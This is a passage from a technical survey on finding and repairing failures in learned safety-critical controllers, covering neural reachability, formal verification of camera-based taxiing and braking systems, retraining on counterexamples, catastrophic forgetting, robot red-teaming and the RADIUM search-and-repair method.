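A neural reachable tube is an approximation, and near its edge a small error in V is enough to misclassify a doomed state as safe. *Boundary Sampling to Learn Predictive Safety Filters via Pontryagin's Maximum Principle* (2026) notes that DeepReach needs a lot of data to locate this edge accurately in complex, high-dimensional systems.

DeepReach also penalises errors in both directions equally, so it is about as likely to overstate safety as to understate it. *ConDR* (Givens, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on a simulated pursuit between two aircraft, for which the right answer could be computed. In a version described by six numbers, DeepReach labelled 1.2% of the unsafe states as safe. ConDR builds the network so that V can never exceed l(x), and penalises errors on the dangerous side more heavily than errors on the safe side. It also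 needs a further penalty, without which the network labelled every state unsafe. With ConDR, the share of missed unsafe states fell to 0.06% while false alarms rose from 0.3% to 0.65% of the safe states, which is worthwhile for most uses.

Givens and colleagues also applied the method to a drone with a 13-dimensional state, where nobody can compute the true tube for comparison. They tested 200,000 random points and derived a bound on the network's error that holds, with 99.9% confidence, over 99% of the region sampled. Failures like the one involving TaxiNet's side marking occur from a few scattered starting positions, so they could lie entirely within the remaining 1%. None of the test systems used a camera.

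Learned methods have reached much larger problems. *Gradient-Free Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Scalable Safety-Critical Control* (Feng, Sahin and colleagues, 2026) avoids relying on the slope of V, which neural networks often get wrong. Its method tries the highest and lowest setting of each control and compares the values of the states that follow. It trains backwards through short windows of time, fixing the learned values for each window before moving to the earlier one. On an 80-dimensional benchmark with a known answer, it wrongly classified about 2% of the states that fail as safe.

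They also trained a value function for a racing car that takes a 128-by-128-pixel image, or more than 16,000 numbers, as input. When a safety filter based on this function could override the driving program, a simulated car had no collisions in 50 trials, some on new tracks. Without the filter, it crashed in about half of the trials. The image is an overhead map of the track in which each pixel is either free or blocked. It contains no paint or shadows, so the result does not show that the method would handle TaxiNet's kind of failure.

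### Proving that no failure exists

Other methods compute with whole sets of states instead of samples. From a box of starting states, the program computes a set that is certain to contain every state the system could reach next, then repeats this from each new set. If none of these sets touches the failure set, every start in the box is safe. This is called sound over-approximation. Its proofs of safety are reliable because the sets never leave out a reachable state. However, the sets can also include unreachable states, so the method can raise a false alarm when only those states are in the failure set.

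The excess can grow quickly. Suppose an aircraft is between 2 and 3 m from the runway centreline and the controller halves that distance every second. After one second, the aircraft is between 1 and 1.5 m away. A program that bounds the position (2 to 3 m) and the correction (1 to 1.5 m) separately computes a range of 0.5 to 2 m, because it includes a 1.5 m correction at 2 m and a 1 m correction at 3 m, neither of which can happen. The computed range widens by half every second. After eight seconds, the program can't show that the aircraft is still on a runway that extends 10 m to each side, although the aircraft is actually within 2 cm of the centreline.

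Computing the failures of a controller that uses a camera requires defining the set of images it might receive. *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (Katz, Corso and colleagues, 2021) does this for TaxiNet by training a second neural network to draw the runway image for a given state, with two extra inputs for variation between images. The researchers joined this network to a small version of the controller that reads 8-by-16-pixel images, and divided the states into cells. For each cell, a verification program bounded the steering commands that any of the generated images could cause and listed the cells the aircraft might enter next. Starting at the runway's edge, the researchers worked backwards, flagging every cell from which the aircraft might enter a flagged one. This proved the unflagged cells safe but left the flagged ones undecided.

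Later work has mainly tried to reduce the number of undecided cells. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems* (Cai, Fan and Bak, 2024) analysed the image generator, the controller and the aircraft's motion over several time steps as one large network, which preserves the link between position and correction. The older method computed a 175% larger set of states that the taxiing aircraft might reach.

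Working backwards from the failure can also remove false alarms. *Backward Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops* (2022) gives the example of a robot that may pass an obstacle on either side. A single forward set without gaps must contain both routes and the obstacle between them, which raises a false alarm. The backward calculation instead finds the states that lead into the obstacle. The robot's starting position is not among them, which proves the robot safe.

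*Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems* (Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett, 2026) combines these techniques with a search for failures. Its test case is a car that brakes for an obstacle, with greyscale images from a generator that Cai and colleagues had trained. In each cell, the program first searches for a failing run, which takes little computation, and attempts a proof only if it finds none.

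| Verdict on 10,000 cells | Cai and colleagues | Akinwande and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Proved safe | 2,669 | 6,536 |
| Failing run found | 3,463 | 3,464 |
| Undecided | 3,868 | 0 |

All but one of the 3,868 undecided cells turned out to be safe. Treating them all as unsafe would have ruled out more than half of the conditions in which the car brakes in time. Settling those cells took about 1,030 of the 1,043 hours on a high-end graphics processor, even though the system's state is just a distance and a speed. With colour images, the program decided over 80% of the cells in 550 hours, and Akinwande and colleagues expect the whole task to take about 3,600 hours.

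These proofs apply to the image generator, not the camera. *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems* (Geng, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses a generator that draws exactly one image per state. This made the computed ranges of the robustness value 1.9 to 69 times narrower on four test problems, but its proofs do not cover changes in lighting. For colour images, Akinwande and colleagues instead give the generator inputs that represent physical conditions such as lighting, so a proof covers a stated range of those conditions. They acknowledge that no formal guarantee connects the generator to a real camera. Katz and colleagues trained their generator on 10,000 images from one 200-metre stretch of runway. If no marking like the one that misled TaxiNet appears in the training images, the generator will not draw one, and a controller that follows such a marking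 off the runway can still pass the proof.

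## Does retraining on found failures repair a learned controller?

Engineers usually repair a neural network by retraining it on different examples, because it has no single line of code to correct. Retraining often removes many failures, but it rarely removes all of them and sometimes adds new ones. It is hard to tell how much of the improvement comes from the failures that the search found, because training on more data, or on more varied data, also helps.

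### One full pass on TaxiNet

Fremont and colleagues began with about 4,000 random runs, of which 55% met the 10-second formula. To diagnose the failures, they plotted the robustness value against each parameter they had varied. TaxiNet failed consistently in the dim light of early morning and did well in the late morning. Between 1,350 and 1,500 m along the runway, the value fell to about −30, which means the aircraft veered off the pavement. The airport map showed that another runway crosses there, and the crossing hid the painted lines in the simulator's images. TaxiNet did much worse under heavy cloud than under a clear sky at 8:00, but better at 14:00. The test with shadows switched off confirmed that the aircraft's shadow, which is faint under cloud, caused the afternoon difference. Because the test with true positions had shown that the network caused the failures, the researchers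 retrained it and left the steering rule unchanged.

They rendered new images in the simulator, where the aircraft's position is known, so every image could be labeled correctly. Each new training set had as many images as the original.

| Version | Training images | Met the formula | Left the runway |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | Boeing's choice | 55% | 9.1% |
| General | Random draws from all conditions | 82% | 3.9% |
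| Evenly spread | Halton sequence over all conditions | 83% | 0.6% |
| Specialised | Extra weight on two stretches with many failures | 86% | 0.5% |

The largest gain, from 55% to 82%, came from retraining on new images drawn from the Scenic program that the researchers had written for the search. They did not train on the failures, which only showed them that the original images had gaps. The same program generated the test runs, so the new network was tested on the same mix of conditions it had trained on. The result gives little evidence of how the network would perform on another runway.

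Spreading the images evenly barely changed how often TaxiNet met the formula, but it reduced runway departures from 3.9% to 0.6%. The worst errors presumably occurred in the gaps that random sampling had left.

Neither version could handle the intersection. For the specialised version, the researchers therefore raised the share of images from 1,200 to 1,600 m along the runway from 20% to 50%, and from the first 400 m from 20% to 35%. The total stayed the same, so the remaining 60% of the runway had only a quarter as many images as before, which probably explains why this version did worse there than the other two retrained versions. At the intersection, the aircraft now rarely left the runway, although it still typically strayed several metres from the centreline.

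The cross-entropy method can find such stretches automatically. The researchers ran it on the general program for about 1,200 simulations. The resulting distribution put about 79% of its weight on starting positions between 1,400 and 1,600 m, 16% on 1,200 to 1,400 m and 5% on the first 200 m. The plots had shown the retrained networks performing worst in the same places.

Even the best version failed in 14% of runs, which Fremont and colleagues call clearly inadequate for a safety-critical system.

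### Adding counterexamples to the old images

Engineers can add failures to the existing training set instead of building a new one. Fremont and colleagues tried this too. They enlarged the general version's training set by 20% and trained that version for another 20 passes through the data.

| Images added to the general version's training set | Met the formula |
|---|---|
| None, no further training | 82% |
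| More general images | 85% |
| Images from the learned failure distribution | 82% |
| Images from around the intersection | 73% |

Retraining on images chosen for their connection with failure worked less well than retraining on ordinary ones, and adding the intersection images made the controller much worse. One likely reason is that the intersection images all came from a 200 m stretch, a tenth of the runway, and raised that stretch's share of the training set from about 10% to 25%. Only a tenth of the test runs started there, so an improvement at the intersection could not make up for even a moderate loss elsewhere. The images themselves may also be part of the problem, because a picture contains less information about the aircraft's position where the painted lines are hidden, and more pictures of the same place do not add the missing information.

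Two years earlier, *Counterexample-Guided Data Augmentation* (Dreossi, Ghosh and colleagues, 2018) had reported much better results. The network had to find cars in artificial road scenes, which a program made by pasting pictures of cars onto backgrounds and adjusting properties such as brightness and contrast. After training on 1,500 images, it found over 98% of the cars in ordinary test images, and over 98% of its detections were correct. The researchers then used four search methods to find images where either figure fell below 75%. They collected 1,500 such images with each method, added half to the training set and kept the other half for testing.

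Retraining on counterexamples from random search raised the network's precision (the share of its reports that were correct) and recall (the share of cars it found) by about 14 percentage points each on the test counterexamples. Cropping, flipping and blurring existing training images, a common alternative, raised each by less than 5 points. Counterexamples from a Halton sequence did slightly better than random ones. Those from the cross-entropy method raised precision by 16 points but recall by only 6, perhaps because the images were too alike. In a separate experiment with random counterexamples, accuracy on ordinary images did not fall.

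The two studies used different baselines and test sets. Dreossi and colleagues compared retraining on counterexamples with retraining on altered copies of old images. On TaxiNet, Fremont and colleagues compared it with retraining on new ordinary images, which worked better. Dreossi and colleagues measured the gain on images they had selected because the original network failed on them, while Fremont and colleagues tested the whole range of conditions, so their results also reflect any losses elsewhere.

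There is still good reason to think counterexamples were more useful for the car detector. It was already right about nearly all ordinary images, so it could learn little from 750 more of them. The general version of TaxiNet failed in 18% of runs, and any batch of ordinary images would have included plenty of difficult ones in realistic proportions. If this explanation is right, searching for training examples is more worthwhile when failures are rarer.

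Results from a guarded controller fit this explanation. In *Neural Simplex Architecture* (2019), a fallback took over from a neural network in 456 of 10,000 runs. About 71,000 training updates from those takeovers improved the network much more than three million extra samples of its original training.

A more recent comparison found a smaller advantage. Luo, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *A Failure-Driven Data Flywheel for Post-Training Vision-Language-Action Models*, retrained driving models to cope with pedestrians who step out from behind a parked vehicle. They generated more training scenes for the conditions in which a model failed most often. With the same training budget, this led to 10.1% fewer predicted collisions than the best alternative way of choosing the scenes.

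Higher accuracy on images does not guarantee a safer vehicle either. In *Semantic Adversarial Deep Learning*, Dreossi, Jha and Seshia (2018) retrained the obstacle detector of a simulated emergency braking system on images it had misclassified. The new detector reached about 92% accuracy on its validation images, but the car still hit obstacles placed in the configurations the search had found, though it braked earlier and hit them at a lower speed. On another version of TaxiNet, Chakraborty and colleagues added failure images to the original training set and shrank the set of failing states by only 20%.

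### Forgetting

A network uses the same weights for everything it has learned, so adjusting them to fit new examples can damage its performance on old ones. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control for Multi-Task Manipulation* (2026) gives an example. After training on new tasks alone, a robot model succeeded at 93% of them, but its success on earlier tasks dropped from 90.8% to 16.6%, and on six of those earlier tasks it dropped to zero.

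The standard precaution against forgetting is replay, which means mixing old examples into the new training data. *Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (Liu, Kim and colleagues, 2026) measures how much replay is necessary. A vision-language-action model is a large network that turns camera images and a written instruction into movements. The researchers trained two such models, along with smaller networks, on ten tasks in succession and recorded how much success on earlier tasks fell.

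Without replay, which mixes old training data in with the new, Nvidia's GR00T N1.5 lost an average of 75 percentage points on earlier tasks in one of the task sets. With 20% of the old data mixed in, it lost almost nothing. With only 2%, the large models lost roughly 10 to 20 points and the small networks 40 to 50. A single-purpose network like TaxiNet's is more like the small networks, so it would probably need a lot of replay. The large models could recover a lost skill after a few further training steps, which suggests that much of the knowledge was still there.

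Replay requires access to the old training data, which a team adapting someone else's model may not have. *Fine-Tuning VLAs with Self-Demonstrated Generative Control* instead has the original model perform its old tasks and uses those runs as the old examples. There is no agreed proportion of old to new data. *RoboCoEvo* (2026), a method for teaching robots to correct specific failures, uses equal amounts, while other studies have used from 10% to 80% old data.

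### Balanced examples and correct labels

Retraining can also teach the wrong rule. Suppose every new example shows a pedestrian stepping out from behind a parked van, and the correct response is always to brake. A network can fit all these examples by braking at every parked van.

To prevent this, Luo and colleagues paired each dangerous scene with a copy that had the same van but no pedestrian. Five rounds of retraining on these pairs raised one driving model's collision-free rate from 39% to 76.5%, and the model braked unnecessarily in at most 1.3% of the scenes without a pedestrian. When the researchers left out the copies without pedestrians, the rate reached 94.4%, but only because the model braked indiscriminately. This version would rank best under a specification that only forbids collisions.

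Dreossi, Jha and Seshia ran into a similar problem when they changed how training penalised mistakes in a network that detects whether there is a cow on the road. One setting raised the network's accuracy on counterexamples from 11% to 89% but lowered its accuracy on ordinary images from 69% to 50%, about the same as guessing. The repair would have looked successful if they had tested it only on counterexamples.

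Correct labels are easy to obtain for TaxiNet because its network only estimates a position, and the simulator provides the true one. They are harder to obtain for a network that chooses actions, because a failed run doesn't show what the network should have done instead. The mistake may also have happened well before the visible failure. *DRARL* (2025) examines disengagements, in which a human driver takes over from self-driving software. A policy trained directly on these recordings passed only slightly more than half of similar test cases. The paper explains that the underlying mistake usually comes before the recorded moment, so the correction has to start earlier.

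Labeling failed runs as failures may not be enough to teach a controller to recover from mistakes. One experiment in *LEAF* (2026), a study of whether robots notice and fix their own mistakes, trained two robot models on successful and failed runs, each labeled with its outcome. At test time, the researchers asked the models to act as in the successful runs. The models became no better at recovering from mistakes, and the experiment does not show why.

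Most repairs therefore rely on another source of correct behaviour. Luo and colleagues used a rule-based driver that knew when the pedestrian would appear. Researchers working with robot arms have used new demonstrations, a reward for completing the task, and the robot's own successful runs.

### Changed conditions and changed shapes

Testing a robot arm under many conditions takes a lot of time, because someone has to change the lighting, move the table and watch dozens of attempts. Majumdar, Sharma and colleagues (2025), in *Predictive Red Teaming*, tried to predict failures without running the robot in the new conditions. Red teaming means deliberately looking for ways to make a system fail. Their method, RoboART, works as follows:

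1. An image-editing model changes ordinary camera images according to a written instruction, for example to make the table blue or add a person beside it. A second model rejects edits that do not follow the instruction.
2. The robot's policy processes each edited image, and the program compares the policy's internal representation with those of familiar images. It flags the image if the difference exceeds a threshold.
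3. The predicted success rate is the share of images that the program does not flag.

In ordinary conditions, the policies succeeded at grasping an object about 65% of the time, so the researchers set the threshold to flag about 35% of ordinary images. If the program then flagged 80% of images with a blue table, the predicted success rate with that table would be 20%.

These predictions were fairly good in more than 500 trials on a real robot under twelve changed conditions, with an average error of 10 percentage points for one policy and 19 for the other. A person standing near the table made little difference, but changing the table's height by a few centimetres reduced success to about 10%. The method cannot predict the effect of changes that are not visible to the camera, such as a heavier object.

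To repair the controller, the researchers collected about 100 demonstrations in each of the three conditions where the policy was predicted to do worst: blue light, a blue table and a different table height. This took about an hour per condition. They then retrained one policy on a mixture of 80% old data and 20% new data. Success rates rose by a factor of two to seven in those conditions, and by a factor of two to five under other colours of light and table, for which they had collected no new data. Success also improved in ordinary conditions. These factors are large partly because the starting rates were low. The researchers compared the retrained policy with the policy before retraining, so the results do not show what 300 demonstrations from other conditions would have achieved.

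Zha, Badithela and colleagues (2025), in *Guiding Data Collection via Factored Scaling Curves*, tested whether the worst condition is the best place to collect data. They trained policies with different amounts of the existing data for each factor, such as lighting or camera position. They used the results to predict how much further demonstrations would help, then collected new ones where the predicted gain was largest. After 100 new demonstrations, average success over five simulated tasks was 66.9%, compared with 58.5% when they collected data only for the factor with the lowest success rate and 55.4% when they divided the demonstrations equally. Collecting only for the worst factor was slightly better than equal division on average, but 16 points worse on one task. Extra data can help little even in a condition that causes many failures, which may have been true of the TaxiNet intersection.

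In *Geometric Red-Teaming for Robotic Manipulation*, Goel, Wang and colleagues (2025) searched instead for plausible object shapes that the robot can no longer handle, which they call CrashShapes. Their program starts with a digital model of an object, moves some points on its surface while holding others fixed, and bends the rest smoothly to match. It tests a batch of altered shapes in simulation, keeps those with the lowest success rates and changes them further.

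One policy plugged in a USB connector in 96% of simulated attempts. The search found two altered plugs that reduced this to 25% and 45%. The researchers then retrained a separate copy of the policy on each altered plug together with the normal one. They used reinforcement learning, which rewarded the policy for inserting the plug, so it did not need demonstrations. They also 3D-printed the altered plugs and tried them on a real robot arm.

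| | Altered plug, before | Altered plug, after | Normal plug, before | Normal plug, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plug 1, simulation | 25% | 87.8% | 96% | 87.5% |
| Plug 1, real robot | 22.5% | 90% | 90% | 85% |
| Plug 2, simulation | 45% | 93.8% | 96% | 96% |
| Plug 2, real robot | 55% | 82.5% | 90% | 95% |

These are large gains, and they carried over to the real robot without further training. Goel and colleagues' figures for plug 1 show that performance on the normal plug fell by 8.5 points in simulation, although they conclude that it did not suffer. The 5-point fall on the real robot could be chance. They tested each retrained policy on the altered plug it had practised with, so the results show that retraining repaired a known failure, but not that the policy would cope with a third shape.

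Zhao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Red-Teaming of Vision-Language-Action Models via Quality Diversity Environment Generation*, did test on new scenes. They changed object positions, the camera, lighting and colours in a simulated kitchen-style task, picking up and placing a bowl. They compared random changes, a search that only maximised failures, and a search that also rewarded variety. The last search grouped scenes by the robot model's internal response to them and looked for a difficult scene in each group.

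Each robot model then trained on its own successful runs in the difficult scenes, with 10% of its original training data mixed in. This requires no demonstrations, but it excludes scenes where the robot never succeeded. In the table, the first number is the success rate on ordinary tasks, and the second is the average over three sets of difficult scenes kept out of training.

| Robot model | Before | Random changes | Failure search | Diverse failure search |
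|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0-FAST | 97% / 37% | 69% / 43% | 83% / 33% | 90% / 45% |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 96% / 50% | 95% / 62% | 87% / 58% | 94% / 74% |
| π0.5 | 98% / 57% | 86% / 63% | 94% / 74% | 96% / 76% |

Retraining on diverse failures gave the best results on difficult scenes for all three models, although for π0.5 the lead over ordinary failure search was small. Training π0-FAST on what the search that only maximised failures found made it worse on both difficult and ordinary scenes. Zhao and colleagues attribute such results to a lack of variety, because that search kept finding a few similar scenes. Every retrained version's success rate on ordinary tasks also fell, by 1 to 28 points, even though the training mixture included the old data.

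## What happens when search and repair alternate?

Most of the retraining described so far used failures of the original controller, which are out of date once the controller changes. A car that now brakes earlier will pass the old tests in which it hit an obstacle, but the car behind may run into it, and nobody has searched for that failure. Dawson, Parashar and Fan (2024) warn in *RADIUM* that this can make engineers overconfident, because the new controller no longer has any of the known failures but still has others. One remedy is to alternate search and repair until the search finds no more failures. Whether this process ever ends depends on what happens to the old counterexamples and how thorough each new search is.

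### Propose, search, redesign

The standard form of this loop is counterexample-guided inductive synthesis. *Tunable Reactive Synthesis for Lipschitz-Bounded Systems with Temporal Logic Specifications* (2017) traces it to Solar-Lezama and colleagues, who developed it for generating computer programs automatically. It starts with an empty list of counterexamples and repeats two steps:

1. Propose a design that satisfies the specification on every counterexample in the list.
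2. Search for conditions in which that design violates the specification, and add them to the list.

The loop ends when either search or repair becomes impossible. If no counterexample exists, the design meets the specification. If no design of the kind being considered can handle all the counterexamples found so far, then no design of that kind can meet the specification.

Suppose a car brakes as hard as it can when an obstacle is d metres ahead, where d is fixed. It needs v²/(2a) metres to stop from speed v at deceleration a. It drives at up to 20 m/s (72 km/h), and its deceleration ranges from 8 m/s² on a dry road to 4 m/s² on a wet one.

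| Round | Proposed d | Counterexample | Distance needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20 m | 20 m/s, 8 m/s² | 25 m |
| 2 | 25 m | 20 m/s, 4 m/s² | 50 m |
| 3 | 50 m | none | |

The loop ends in round 3, since 50 m is enough at the highest speed on the wettest road.

Suppose a new rule forbids the car from braking for anything more than 40 m away, perhaps because its camera often mistakes distant signs for obstacles. The wet-road counterexample requires d to be at least 50 and the new rule requires it to be at most 40, so no value of d works, and more searching cannot change that. The engineers have to relax the rule, fit better tyres or let the loop vary something else. If they set d to 40 and limit the speed to about 17.9 m/s (64 km/h), the car can stop in time on a wet road because v²/8 is then at most 40.

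The loop gives a clear answer here because the design is a single number and the requirements are simple inequalities. With a neural network, training can fail to fix every counterexample even if some network could fix them all.

### Why old counterexamples have to stay on the list

Every added counterexample makes the next design harder to compute. Ghosh (2019), in *Oracle-Guided Design and Analysis of Learning-Based Cyber-Physical Systems*, studied controllers that plan a few seconds of commands at a time and must finish each plan before the vehicle needs it. Earlier researchers had kept the calculation small by storing only the latest counterexample, but Ghosh points out that search and repair can then alternate forever.

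Suppose the designer of the braking car doesn't know about the 40 m rule, so the search has to discover violations of it. At d = 40, the search finds that the car fails on a wet road, and the designer raises d to 50. The search then finds the car braking needlessly for a sign 45 m away. A designer who remembers only the sign goes back to 40, sees the car fail on the wet road again, and returns to 50. With both counterexamples on the list, the designer can see immediately that no d works.

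In Ghosh's example, a car tries to get past other traffic to reach its goal. The car in front may move to block it, and the car behind may hit it if it stops. Proving that the goal is out of reach requires at least three counterexamples at once. Some recent methods therefore accept a growing list of counterexamples, including *A Stackelberg Game Approach for Signal Temporal Logic Control Synthesis* (2025). For a neural network, the training set serves as the list, so replaying old examples to limit forgetting also makes this kind of cycle less likely.

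### When the loop ends

Keeping every counterexample does not guarantee that the alternation between search and repair will end. A search that stops at the first failure it finds might return a case in which the car needs 25 m, then 30, then 32.5, then 33.75, with each increase half the size of the last. The designer raises d to match each time, but d never passes 35. A search that always returned the worst case would have given 50 m immediately.

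In *A Robust Optimisation Perspective on Counterexample-Guided Repair of Neural Networks*, Boetius, Leue and Sutter (2023) use a sequence of this kind to prove that the loop can run forever, even on a model with one adjustable number. They consider a model on its own, outside any vehicle, and a specification that limits its outputs over a set of inputs. The first four rows of the table assume that the search always returns the worst counterexample.

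| What engineers repair | Does the loop always end? |
|---|---|
| Linear model, linear specification | Yes |
| Single artificial neuron, each input within a fixed range | Yes |
| Neural network, bounded inputs | Unknown |
| Neural network, unbounded inputs | No |
| Any model, when the search may return any counterexample | No |

For a linear model, the worst counterexample always lies at a corner of the input set, which has finitely many corners, so the loop must run out of new counterexamples. This argument fails for a neural network because the worst input can lie anywhere inside the set and can move whenever the weights change. Most practical repairs belong in the "unknown" row.

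Ghosh proves a weaker guarantee for controllers, assuming that the search returns the worst case, the range of commands is bounded, and the robustness value changes gradually as the commands change. The loop then either ends or reaches a controller whose worst violation is smaller than any tolerance chosen beforehand. Suppose the tolerance is 0.1 and changing a command by some amount never changes the robustness value by more than that amount. If a command violates the requirement by more than 0.1 on a counterexample, every command within 0.1 of it also violates the requirement on that counterexample. The next proposal must therefore be at least 0.1 away, and a bounded range can hold only a finite number of proposals spaced this far apart.

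For one command between −1 and 1, that means about 20 rounds. For ten commands, it could mean about 20¹⁰ (ten trillion) rounds, so the guarantee has little practical use except for very small problems.

Search-and-repair loops often end much sooner than the theory requires. Boetius and colleagues repaired several kinds of network, including one that classifies handwritten digits and others that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. On these larger networks, repair was usually faster when the search stopped at the first counterexample instead of looking for the worst one, because each round took much less time, even though more rounds were needed. On the digit network, they saved more time by running a fast falsifier first and using an exhaustive verifier only when the falsifier found no more counterexamples.

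The loop can also end without fixing a model that could be repaired. For some simple linear models, Boetius and colleagues imposed the specification at every corner at once instead of running the loop. This direct method finds a repair whenever one exists. Under the stricter of two specifications, it made 72% of the models comply, compared with 58% for the better of two loop-based methods, so the loop must have missed some repairable models.

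Exhaustive search also makes it possible to train a controller together with a safety certificate, a mathematical function that proves the controller safe. One common certificate, the barrier function, assigns a number to every state. The number must be positive at every starting state and negative at every failure state, and the controller must never take the system from a state with a positive number to one whose number is zero or negative. If these conditions hold, no run can reach a failure state.

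Training adjusts the controller and the barrier function until they meet these conditions at a sample of states. A verifier then searches the entire permitted range for a state that violates a condition, and the loop adds any such state to the sample and trains again. Once the verifier finds no violations, the certificate is valid, however rough the training was. The proof applies to the mathematical model of the vehicle, though, so a camera causes the same difficulty here as in reachability analysis.

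### RADIUM

For a car that steers by camera, engineers usually have no search guaranteed to find the worst case and no way to prove that a better network doesn't exist. RADIUM uses random sampling in place of both and stops after a fixed number of rounds. It extends Dawson and Fan's 2023 method to systems with cameras, and its journal version appeared in *IEEE Transactions on Robotics* in 2025.

Let φ stand for the environment parameters, θ for the controller's adjustable numbers, and J(θ, φ) for the cost of a run, which is high when the run goes badly. A run fails if J exceeds a threshold J*. For a given controller, RADIUM draws conditions with a probability density proportional to

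p₀(φ) · exp(−[J* − J(θ, φ)]₊).

Here p₀(φ) describes how common the conditions are, and [z]₊ is z when z is positive and zero otherwise, though the software uses a smoothed version. The exponential is 1 for every failure and shrinks as the margin of passing grows. In 2023, Dawson and Fan used exp(J), which multiplied a failure's weight by about 2.7 for every extra unit of cost. RADIUM therefore favors severe failures over common ones much less than their method did.

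A matching formula describes repaired controllers. Given the current failures φ₁ to φₙ, the density is proportional to

p₀(θ) · exp(−(1/n) Σ [J(θ, φᵢ) − J*]₊).

This time p₀(θ) is higher for controllers close to the original. The exponential is 1 for a controller that passes in all n conditions, and it falls as the average excess over the threshold rises. Picking the single most probable controller would be the same as ordinary retraining with a penalty for changing the network too much. Sampling adds random variation, and Dawson and colleagues found that this led to better controllers.

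Sampling directly from these distributions could trap the search in one group of failures. RADIUM therefore multiplies both exponents by a number τ that rises from near 0 to near 1, a technique called tempering. Suppose the threshold is 10, and the car has a cost of 12 on the 20% of days with fog and 5 on the rest, which are clear. With τ at 0, fog makes up 20% of the draws. In a ten-round run with the schedule used in the experiments, τ is 0.39 in the first round, which raises the share of fog to 64%, and 0.99 in the last, which raises it to 97%. Early rounds still include many ordinary conditions, from which the search can reach other failures.

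The full algorithm works like this:

1. Draw a small population of controllers, usually five or ten, and as many sets of conditions.
2. Raise τ.
3. Hold the conditions fixed and use Markov chains to draw new controllers from the repair distribution.
4. Hold the controllers fixed and use Markov chains to draw new conditions from the failure distribution, averaged over all the controllers.
5. Go back to step 2 until the set number of rounds is complete, then return the most probable controller and the failures that now challenge it.

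In the 2023 version, step 4 attacked only the best current design. Neither version keeps a permanent list of counterexamples, so a later round could in principle undo an earlier repair. Working with several failures at once and staying close to the original controller make this less likely but do not rule it out.

As in the 2023 method, the Markov chains can run with or without gradients. For a camera-based system, the gradient of the cost has to account for the vehicle's motion, the neural network and the rendered image. Dawson and colleagues had to write their own simulator to calculate this gradient, and the simulator's graphics are simple.

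### What the two theorems establish

The first theorem is the bound already described for Dawson and Fan's method. If the cost is smooth, the number of sampling steps per round grows roughly with the square of the number of parameters. The driving networks have about 64,000 parameters, which squared is about four billion, but the experiments used at most 100 steps per round. The bound therefore guarantees nothing about runs this short.

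In the second theorem, Dawson and colleagues derive how often the loop would visit each controller if search and repair alternated forever, with one controller, one set of conditions and the unsmoothed formulas. The result is p₀(θ) multiplied by a factor that is 1 for a controller that never fails and lower for one that fails often or badly.

The derivation assumes that a single joint distribution fits both sampling steps. This holds only if the cost is the sum of one term that depends on the controller and another that depends on the conditions. With such a cost, one controller cannot be better than another in sunshine and worse in fog, which is the kind of difference that matters in repair.

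In a small example, p₀(θ) favours two controllers equally, and two conditions are equally common. One controller passes by a margin of 1 in both conditions. The other passes by 1 in the first condition but fails the second, exceeding the threshold by 2. According to the formula, the loop should visit the failing controller 18% as often as the safe one, but calculating the two steps directly gives 40%. The loop still prefers the safe controller, but less strongly than the theorem implies.

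### How well RADIUM worked

The main evidence comes from 12 simulated problems, including drone swarms, power grids, driving by camera and robot grasping. Dawson and colleagues compared RADIUM with two other methods that search for failures and retrain the controller. Adversarial gradient descent uses gradients to find the worst failure it can, repairs the controller and repeats. Learning to Collide searches for failures by reinforcement learning and needs no gradients. Each method had the same number of samples, and the researchers tested each final controller in 1,000 random conditions.

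On the problems without a camera, gradient-based RADIUM produced lower failure rates than adversarial gradient descent, and gradient-free RADIUM did better than Learning to Collide. With a camera, adversarial gradient descent lost its advantage over Learning to Collide, probably because gradients become unreliable when one object hides another. RADIUM was less affected because its Markov chains can reject steps based on a bad gradient.

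Dawson and colleagues credit gradients with costs ten times lower and half as many iterations in the best cases. Sample counts also leave out differences in computing time. Calculating the gradient made a simulated run 2.5 to 4.7 times slower on the driving and drone problems, so halving the iterations would not save time there.

A lower failure rate can also come from more cautious driving. In the motorway problem, the car was supposed to overtake two other vehicles, but the repaired controller avoided collisions by giving up the risky manoeuvre.

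The researchers then tried the motorway controllers on a physical one-tenth-scale car. The original failed in 5 of 20 runs and the repaired version in 1 of 20, hence the paper's claim of a fivefold improvement. With so few runs, the 95% confidence intervals for the failure rates are wide, at about 9% to 49% for the original and 0.1% to 25% for the repaired version. If the two controllers were equally safe, a split at least this uneven would occur about 18% of the time.

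The evidence from simulation is much stronger, with failures falling from 4.4% to 0.6% of 1,000 runs. However, the original controller failed far more often on the real car than in simulation, which suggests that the simulator lacked something important.

### Adversarial training for driving

Self-driving car researchers alternate search and repair in much longer training runs. An attacker controls another vehicle and looks for movements that make the driving policy fail, then the policy trains on the resulting scenes. Several recent methods build on CAT, a 2023 system that considers the paths another vehicle might plausibly take and picks one likely to cause a collision.

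*Preference-Guided Adversarial Policy Optimization for Long-Tail Robust Driving* (2026) trains both the attacker and the driver. The attacker generates paths for another vehicle, and the method estimates how badly the current driver would do against each. It then trains the attacker to produce more damaging paths without straying too far from normal traffic. Damage includes any loss of the driver's reward, so the attacker also learns to make the car stall or leave the road. The driver then trains against the new attacks, and the cycle repeats.

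The researchers tested the drivers in five kinds of traffic, one recorded and four adversarial. The average crash rate was 32.0% after training on recorded traffic alone, 27.9% with CAT and 24.0% with the new method. It was 25.8% with an attacker that selected damaging paths but did not learn. The attacker's learning therefore accounts for slightly less than half of the gain over CAT. These are averages over six learning algorithms, and repeated runs typically varied by 2 to 4 points, so the smaller differences are uncertain.

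The new method also beat CAT in recorded traffic, with a crash rate of 15.9% versus 18.3%. Always choosing the most damaging path worked worse than choosing with some randomness, which agrees with the earlier evidence against repairing only the worst case. The paper proves that the alternation converges to a stable balance between attacker and driver, but the proof assumes that both sides optimise perfectly in every round, which real training does not do.

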